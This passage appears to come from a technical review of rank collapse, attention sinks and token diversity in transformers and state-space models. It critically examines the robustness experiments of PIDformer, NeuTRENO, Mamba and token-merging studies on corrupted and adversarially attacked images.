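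Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 7B are old models, so these error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The later Gemma 2 reduces the underlying problem by limiting attention in some layers to a window of nearby tokens. Barbero, Banino and colleagues point out that this stops the attention weights in those layers from spreading over the whole prompt.

### Sensitivity can shift to the first token

Under a causal mask, mixing can make a model less sensitive to recent tokens and more sensitive to early ones. Barbero, Banino and colleagues bound how strongly the last token's final vector depends on input token i by a sum over all paths between them through the layers. Each path contributes the product of its attention weights, with 1 added to the weight wherever the path stays at the same position, to account for the skip connection. Early tokens have more paths to the last token because information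 can only move forward in the sequence.

Suppose there are two tokens, and each layer takes half of its output from the skip connection and half from uniform causal attention. The second token keeps three quarters of its own value in each layer and takes the rest from the first. After 12 layers, its sensitivity to its own input is

```
0.75^12  =  0.03
```

and its sensitivity to the first token is 0.97. The two add up to one at every depth, so the network does not amplify a disturbance. It does become almost blind to a change in the second token, while a change in the first token affects both outputs almost fully.

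If every layer uses the same attention matrix and a suitable normalisation, the last token depends only on the first in the limit of increasing depth. Barbero, Banino and colleagues regard this as a limiting case that real models can avoid in many ways. Their bound also treats attention weights as independent of the input. In practice, changing a word can change how other tokens distribute their attention, which may affect the output more than the change in the word's own value vector.

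### Attention sinks limit how far a change spreads

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that trained models use attention sinks to control this mixing. A head that attends to a sink, usually the first token, adds almost nothing to the other tokens, because the sink's value vector is close to zero.

For example, suppose three text tokens attend equally to themselves and one another, with skip connections and no mask. Without a sink, changing one token by 1 changes the attention output of the others by 1/3. If every text token gives 80% of its attention to a sink with a value of zero, this falls to 1/15. After ten layers without the sink, the other two tokens have changed 99.7% as much as the altered token. With the sink, they have changed 63% as much.

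Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues extend the earlier path bound to several attention heads:

```
‖ ∂v_j^(L) / ∂v_i^(0) ‖  ≤  C^L · Σ_paths  a_(j,k_{L−1}) ⋯ a_(k_1,i)
```

Here v_j^(L) is the vector of token j after L layers, and C is the largest Lipschitz constant of any layer. Each a is the sum of the attention weights of all heads between two positions, plus a contribution from the skip connection if the positions are the same. The sum over all input tokens i is the same for every attention pattern. In this bound, a sink therefore moves sensitivity to the first token without reducing the total. This makes the model more stable if the first token is a start-of-text marker, because the marker is always the same.

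The direct test used one passage about Shakespeare, in which Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best". They measured how much this changed the vectors throughout Gemma 7B. Removing the start marker made the vectors change much more, and it also made the attention patterns smoother.

This fits the theory, but removing the marker also gives Gemma an input unlike those it was trained on. The same study shows how disruptive this can be. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues trained two small language models of about 120 million parameters, one with a start marker always in first place and one without a fixed marker. They then tested each model with and without the marker:

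| Start marker in training | Start marker in the test | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in first place | Present | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Always in first place | Absent | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Not fixed in first place | Present | 65.1% | 2.69 |
| Not fixed in first place | Absent | 65.2% | 2.70 |

The first model hardly works without its marker, so a larger response to a changed word might result from general malfunction. The second model uses whatever token comes first as its sink and does not need the marker. A fairer test would weaken the sinks during training and then compare models that predict text equally well.

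In another measurement, the token deviation μ was larger with the start marker than without it, and the gap widened with prompt length. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the marker prevents collapse. But a single very long token vector can produce a large μ, so the marker's own vector could explain part of the gap if it was long in the last layer.

The comparison across models avoids this problem. If sinks restrain mixing, deeper models and models with longer contexts should need more of them. In LLaMA 3.1, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the 8B model (32 layers), 73% in the 70B model (80 layers) and 78% in the 405B model (126 layers). Among small models trained on the same number of tokens, those with a context of 128 tokens had almost no sinks and those with longer contexts had many more, although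 their final losses were similar.

The theory predicts both trends, but they could have other causes. Larger models have many more heads, and a specialised head's attention must go somewhere when the pattern it detects is absent. One head in Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. This sink effectively turns the head off, which limits mixing whether or not training selected it for that purpose. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how the first token attracts this attention. The token's key vector is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it acts like a fixed bias in the scores.

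The account based on sinks treats less mixing as a protection, and the other treats averaging as one, but they concern different outputs. Mixing reduces a disturbance in the token where it began but spreads it to tokens it would not otherwise reach. A language model that predicts from the last token may therefore benefit from less mixing if the disturbance is elsewhere, whereas a classifier that uses the average of all tokens may benefit from more.

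### The cost of restoring the differences

Dong and colleagues warn that feed-forward layers with large Lipschitz constants can amplify disturbances. They base this warning on earlier work and do not test it. If every layer can stretch distances by a factor of 2, the worst-case amplification after 12 layers is 2^12, or 4,096.

Stretching does not necessarily increase overall sensitivity. If averaging shrinks a disturbance to 1/50 of its size and a feed-forward layer then multiplies it by 50, it returns to its original size. The danger comes from disturbances that did not shrink first, such as rounding errors that enter after the averaging.

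Another example is a shift that all tokens share. Averaging leaves it unchanged. A feed-forward layer processes one token at a time, so it cannot distinguish a shared shift from a difference between tokens. In the three-token example from the first section, four layers shrink all differences to 1/256 of their original size. A feed-forward layer that multiplies by 256 would restore the distance of 8.9 between the first two tokens, but it would also enlarge a shared shift of 0.01 to 2.56, more than a quarter of that distance.

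Brightening an image adds the same amount to every pixel, so if the first layer is linear, it shifts every patch's token by the same vector. A network that collapses its tokens and then separates them again could therefore be more sensitive to brightness than one that keeps them apart throughout. An attention head that subtracts the average token from each token avoids this problem by removing the shared shift before any layer can amplify it.

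## Experiments with corrupted and adversarial inputs

Two small vision transformers with more diverse tokens, NeuTRENO (2023) and PIDformer (2024), classified corrupted and adversarial images more accurately than a standard model of the same size. They were also more accurate on unaltered images, so token diversity is only one possible reason for the improvement. Later experiments have examined state-space models, training on corrupted images and merging similar tokens. None of these experiments changed only token diversity.

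### The tests

Researchers usually train an image classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then test it on harder images:

- ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that tend to fool classifiers.
- ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-O shows objects from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, to test whether a model can detect that they are unfamiliar.
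- Gradient-based attacks alter each pixel slightly, in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

The usual score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error. It divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, and averages the results. Lower is better. A score of 71 means that the model's error averages 71% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 71% of the images.

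The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks an image x in a single step:

```
x_attacked  =  x + ε · sign(∂ℒ/∂x)
```

Here ℒ is the loss, and ε is the maximum change allowed to any pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change within ε.

### PIDformer and NeuTRENO

Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues compared PIDformer, which feeds the first layer's values back into every attention layer, with DeiT-tiny, a vision transformer with 12 layers, three heads per layer and 192 numbers per token. They ran FGSM and PGD attacks with ε set to 3/255, or three brightness levels out of 255. They also used random noise, a sparse attack called SLD, and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores alone.

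The last column of the table shows what PIDformer would have scored if it had kept the same share of its clean accuracy as the baseline did. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test | DeiT-tiny | PIDformer | Expected from clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| FGSM | 33.6 | 38.5 | 34.1 |
| PGD | 12.0 | 15.1 | 12.2 |
| SPSA | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
| SLD | 69.3 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
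| Random noise | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 6.9 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 32.8 | 34.9 | 33.3 |

The corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 71.2 to 68.4, and the detection score on ImageNet-O rose from 17.5 to 19.2. PIDformer kept its advantage under FGSM and PGD at other attack strengths. Its tokens also had a lower average cosine similarity, especially in the later layers.

NeuTRENO, which uses only the proportional part of this feedback, improved less. Nguyen and colleagues report that its corruption error was 70.1, compared with 71.6 for DeiT-tiny. Accuracy rose from 6.9% to 8.2% on ImageNet-A and from 32.8% to 33.8% on ImageNet-R. Token similarity also fell.

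NeuTRENO's gain of 0.8 points on clean images is unlikely to be due to differences between training runs, because the standard deviation over five runs was below 0.1 points for both models. Neither paper gives standard deviations for the robustness tests. The two papers report corruption errors of 71.6 and 71.2 for what appears to be the same baseline, since its other scores are identical, and this gives a hint of the uncertainty. The improvements of 1.5 and 2.8 are larger than this difference of 0.4.

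### Other explanations for the gains

Models that do better on ordinary images usually do better on unfamiliar ones too, and *Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses* (Yang, 2026) cites earlier work that found this relationship to be strong. PIDformer also improved results on uncorrupted inputs, raising the image segmentation score from 35.7 to 37.4 and lowering perplexity on WikiText-103 from 34.3 to 33.5. Its gains on corrupted inputs may therefore simply come from its being a better model overall.

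Higher clean accuracy probably does not explain all of the improvement in robustness. PIDformer gained more under attack than the simple proportional rule predicts. It also reduced corruption error by almost twice as much as NeuTRENO did, although their clean accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. Something else about PIDformer must have helped, but not necessarily its token diversity. Its feedback also gives every layer direct access to early image features, changes the lengths of the token vectors, and provides a shorter path for gradients during training.

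In a segmentation experiment, NeuTRENO beat the baseline with feedback strengths between 0.2 and 1, but at a strength of 2 its score dropped to 26.3, far below the baseline's 35.7. With feedback strength c, fixed attention and no other weights, each layer multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by λ − c. At c = 2 this factor is below −1 for every non-constant pattern with a real eigenvalue, so the differences between tokens would grow and change sign in every layer. If something similar happened in the trained model, its predictions were poor even though its tokens were very diverse.

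The attacks could also have been stronger. Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues list 20 PGD steps with a step size of 0.15. If the unit is brightness levels, a pixel can reach the limit of 3 only if all 20 steps move it in the same direction. If the unit is the full brightness range, each step is about 13 times as large as the permitted change, so the attack cannot make fine adjustments. The SPSA attack had a limit of 0.1, over eight times that of PGD, yet the baseline classified 65.8% of the images correctly. A stronger attack would probably lower both models' scores, perhaps by different amounts.

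PIDformer still misclassified 85% of the images under PGD. Neither model was trained on attacked images, which is a common defense for classifiers. PIDformer's advantage might shrink or disappear if both were, and larger models might also respond differently.

### Stable features and accurate answers

Changing the training data can improve robustness without any change to the architecture. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 10,000 blurred photographs. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 75.3% on new blurred images but hardly changed on noisy or clean ones. The researchers call this adversarial training, although they used ordinary blur and noise instead of attacks designed to fool the model.

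They also compared the model's internal features for each image and its blurred copy. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each token vector using a small number of active features. Fine-tuning made the model better at classifying blurred images but barely changed the similarity between the clean and blurred features, so the features had not become noticeably less sensitive to blur.

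*Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds ten learned tokens to pretrained vision models. It reports that this greatly increased the similarity between the features of clean and attacked images in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. This similarity is useful only if the features still distinguish between objects.

Both studies compare two versions of an image, whereas rank collapse concerns how similar the tokens are within one image. An attack can strongly affect a model whose tokens are very similar within each image, or barely affect one whose tokens are diverse.

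### How to isolate token diversity

NeuTRENO's feedback term offers a way to separate diversity from access to the first layer. Write v̄ for the mean value vector of a layer and r_i for the difference between token i's value vector and that mean. Then

```
c (v_i⁰ − v_i)  =  c (v̄⁰ − v̄)  +  c (r_i⁰ − r_i)
```

where the superscript 0 refers to the first layer. The first term on the right adds the same vector to every token, so it cannot restore their differences. The second averages to zero across the tokens and affects only their differences.

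Researchers could train one model with both terms, one with only the shared term and one with only the individual term. If the shared term alone produced most of the robustness gain, diversity would not be the main cause. If the individual term alone produced most of it, diversity would be more likely to be the cause, but this term also carries information about the image.

A fourth model could address that problem by replacing r_i⁰ with a fixed vector for each position, which would keep the tokens distinct without adding information about the image. If that model did not become more robust, the benefit would come from the information in the differences between tokens, not from diversity itself.

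Researchers would also have to compare the models at the same clean accuracy. Stopping the better model early would be a crude way to do this, because training time may affect robustness. Training each version at several sizes and durations would show whether the diverse models are more robust at every level of clean accuracy. Researchers would need to train each version several times and tune the attacks to each model. It would also be important to measure token similarity on the corrupted images, since corruption might change it.

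*Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) combines two of the necessary measurements. For the same video models, it measures the average cosine similarity between patch tokens in each block, and the accuracy lost when most patches are missing:

```
relative drop  =  (accuracy on full clips − accuracy with missing patches) / accuracy on full clips
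```

A fall from 80% to 60% counts the same as one from 40% to 30%, which partly corrects for differences in clean accuracy. The study omits results for the UCF101 dataset because all models did so badly with missing patches that the comparison was uninformative. An attack that leaves every model near chance would also make the comparison uninformative.

This study treats robustness to missing patches as a sign that information has spread across the whole clip. More mixing would then make a model more robust, the opposite of what PIDformer's theory suggests. Both could be true, since mixing protects against the loss of a patch but also spreads disturbances. But the models were trained differently, so a correlation between similarity and robustness would not show that one causes the other.

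### Noise at the start or end of a sequence

In state-space models, the position of the noise can matter far more than its amount. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained four small models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. Each pixel was a token, giving a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A class token at the end collected the information for the classifier. At test time only, they replaced some of the pixels with random noise. Accuracy in per cent was:

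| Model | No noise | Last 32 tokens | Middle 32 | First 32 | Last 96 | First 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 12.6 | 51.5 | 65.8 | 9.8 | 64.7 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 15.0 | 40.5 | 46.6 | 13.8 | 46.0 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 65.4 | 47.7 | 65.0 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 44.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 |

Noise in the last row of pixels, about 3% of the image, left Mamba with little advantage over guessing, which would give 10% accuracy, while noise in the first row hardly affected it. Even ten noisy tokens at the end reduced its accuracy to 34.8%.

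This experiment mainly tests recency bias. The class token comes immediately after the noise, so the noisy pixels influence it most. Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement to expose the bias. They note that averaging all the outputs or placing the class token in the middle is generally more robust. Either change could protect the classifier without making the pixel tokens more diverse.

Rank collapse is an unlikely explanation for Mamba's result. The models had only three layers, which leaves little depth for a gradual collapse. Excessive causal mixing should also have made the first tokens matter most, as they do in causal attention, but Mamba showed the reverse. The transformer did lose more accuracy when the noise was at the start, but that may reflect a disturbed attention sink. Wang and colleagues connect it to earlier work on such sinks.

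The results also vary too much to support a general claim that SSMs are fragile. H3, another SSM, lost 8.5 points from noise in the last 32 tokens, while Mamba lost 54.8. With noise in the last 96 tokens, H3 was still more accurate than the transformer.

One possible reason is that Mamba's memory decay depends on the input, while H3 uses the same decay at every position. A Mamba memory entry that keeps a fraction exp(−Δ) of its content at each token, where Δ is the step size, still holds 73% of its earlier content after 32 tokens if Δ is 0.01. If unfamiliar noise raised Δ to 0.5, only about one ten-millionth would remain. The noise would then erase the image from memory as well as add false information. Measuring the step sizes on noisy tokens would test this explanation.

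In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced a quarter or nearly half of an image's pixels with pixels from another class, such as horses. The SSMs chose the new class much more often when the replaced pixels came at the end of the sequence. For the transformer, it made little difference which end they replaced. This shows which part of the sequence each model relies on, but the attack is not subtle, because a large part of the image shows the new class.

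From the image experiments, Wang and colleagues infer that SSM-based language models may give late instructions too much weight compared with earlier ones.

Their polarisation method could help show whether recency or smoothing causes the loss of accuracy under noise. Researchers could repeat the noise test in shallow and deep models, using only the entry that never fades (A = 1) or only the one that holds just the current token (A = 0). If A = 1 restored most of the accuracy, recency would be the likelier cause. If A = 0 helped more, especially in deeper models, the result would point to smoothing.

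### Merging similar tokens

Engineers can make a vision transformer faster by merging similar tokens or discarding unimportant ones as the image passes through the network. Most methods remove the same number of tokens in every layer. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, found that removing most of them late preserves more accuracy, particularly on corrupted images. For a network of L layers, their standard schedule removes

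```
r(ℓ)  =  R ℓ² / (1² + 2² + ⋯ + L²)
```

tokens in layer ℓ, where R is the total number removed. In a 12-layer model, 69% of the removals take place in the last four layers.

They tested the schedule on DeiT-S, a larger relative of DeiT-tiny, without retraining it. Both schedules reduced computation by about 26%. Accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, was:

| Severity of corruption | Same number in every layer | Mostly late | Gain in points |
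|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.40 | 79.68 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 70.52 | 71.04 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 59.06 | 59.89 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 37.99 | 39.16 | 1.17 |

At the highest severity, the full model reached 39.40% accuracy, so late merging recovered 83% of what uniform merging had lost. Removing most tokens early was 0.9 to 2.2 points worse than removing them evenly. Late removal also helped with four other reduction methods and in all nine image models that Cha and colleagues tested.

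The late schedule's advantage seems to come from leaving the early layers undisturbed. It cannot come from keeping many separate tokens in the final layers, because the late schedule removes more tokens in total and leaves fewer at the end.

This is still not a direct test of rank collapse, which keeps all the tokens but makes them alike. Merging two identical tokens removes a duplicate, so the remaining tokens can become more diverse on average.

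Cha and colleagues attribute the benefit to how disturbances travel through the network. They added a random vector to each patch token, scaled to 10% of the token's length. When they did this in an early layer, the final class token changed by about 6% of its length for clean images and 7% to 9% for corrupted ones. Disturbing later layers changed it less.

They call this amplification, even though the final change is below 10%. The term makes sense compared with plain averaging, where independent disturbances largely cancel. If the class token were the average of 196 equally long patch tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.5, it would change by only about 1%. The network passes on much more of the disturbance than averaging would, and even more when the image is corrupted. The experiment does not show whether token similarity contributes to this.

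The gain may also grow for a simpler reason. On a badly corrupted image, the leading classes may have similar scores, so even a small disturbance from merging can change the answer. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gain depends partly on this.

### When noise changes which tokens look alike

Similar tokens could make merging unreliable, because noise can easily change which pairs are the most similar. For example, changes of 0.05 can reverse the order of three pairs with similarities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, but not of three pairs with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

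For 1,000 images, Yang ranked all pairs of tokens in DeiT-3 Base by similarity before and after adding strong noise to the image. The correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.88 in the early layers to 0.27 in the deep ones. Yang attributes this to tokens becoming more alike with depth, citing earlier work.

Another of Yang's measurements complicates that explanation. The Frobenius distance between the clean and noisy similarity matrices rose from about 25 in the early layers to 78 in the deep ones. If the matrices contain cosine similarities between 196 patches, a typical entry changed by 0.13 in the early layers and 0.40 in the deep ones. Such large changes would be impossible if the tokens were nearly identical to one another in both versions of the image. The noise must have substantially changed the similarities themselves, not just the order of nearly equal values.

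Cha and colleagues tested how much these unreliable rankings matter by making the model merge the same tokens in a corrupted image as in the clean original. This recovered less accuracy than moving the merging to later layers, even though the later merging still relied on similarities from the corrupted image. Choosing the wrong pairs therefore seems to be a smaller problem than merging too early.

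The two studies appear to disagree about whether corruption makes token reduction more harmful. Yang concludes that accuracy breaks down, meaning it falls by more than five percentage points, at the same level of reduction on clean and unfamiliar images. Cha and colleagues find that reduction lowers accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones, but their uniform schedule lost only 1.4 points at the highest severity, so their result concerns much milder damage.

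Yang's breaking points also differ slightly between clean and unfamiliar images. Existing methods can remove roughly 161/L tokens per layer from clean images before accuracy breaks down, and 203/L from unfamiliar ones, where L is the number of layers. In a 24-layer model, that is about 6.7 and 8.5 tokens. The higher limit does not necessarily mean that the model tolerates merging better on unfamiliar images, because its accuracy on them starts lower, which makes a five-point loss a larger share of it.

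Yang also found that keeping the tokens varied does not guarantee accuracy. Yang measured the average correlation between features across an image's tokens, which is high when the tokens vary in only a few directions. Under heavy compression, the merging methods ToMe and MCTF raised this correlation to 0.43. PiToMe kept it at about 0.22, the same as in the full model, but was the least accurate of the methods. According to Yang, PiToMe matched similar tokens correctly but failed to protect the important ones.
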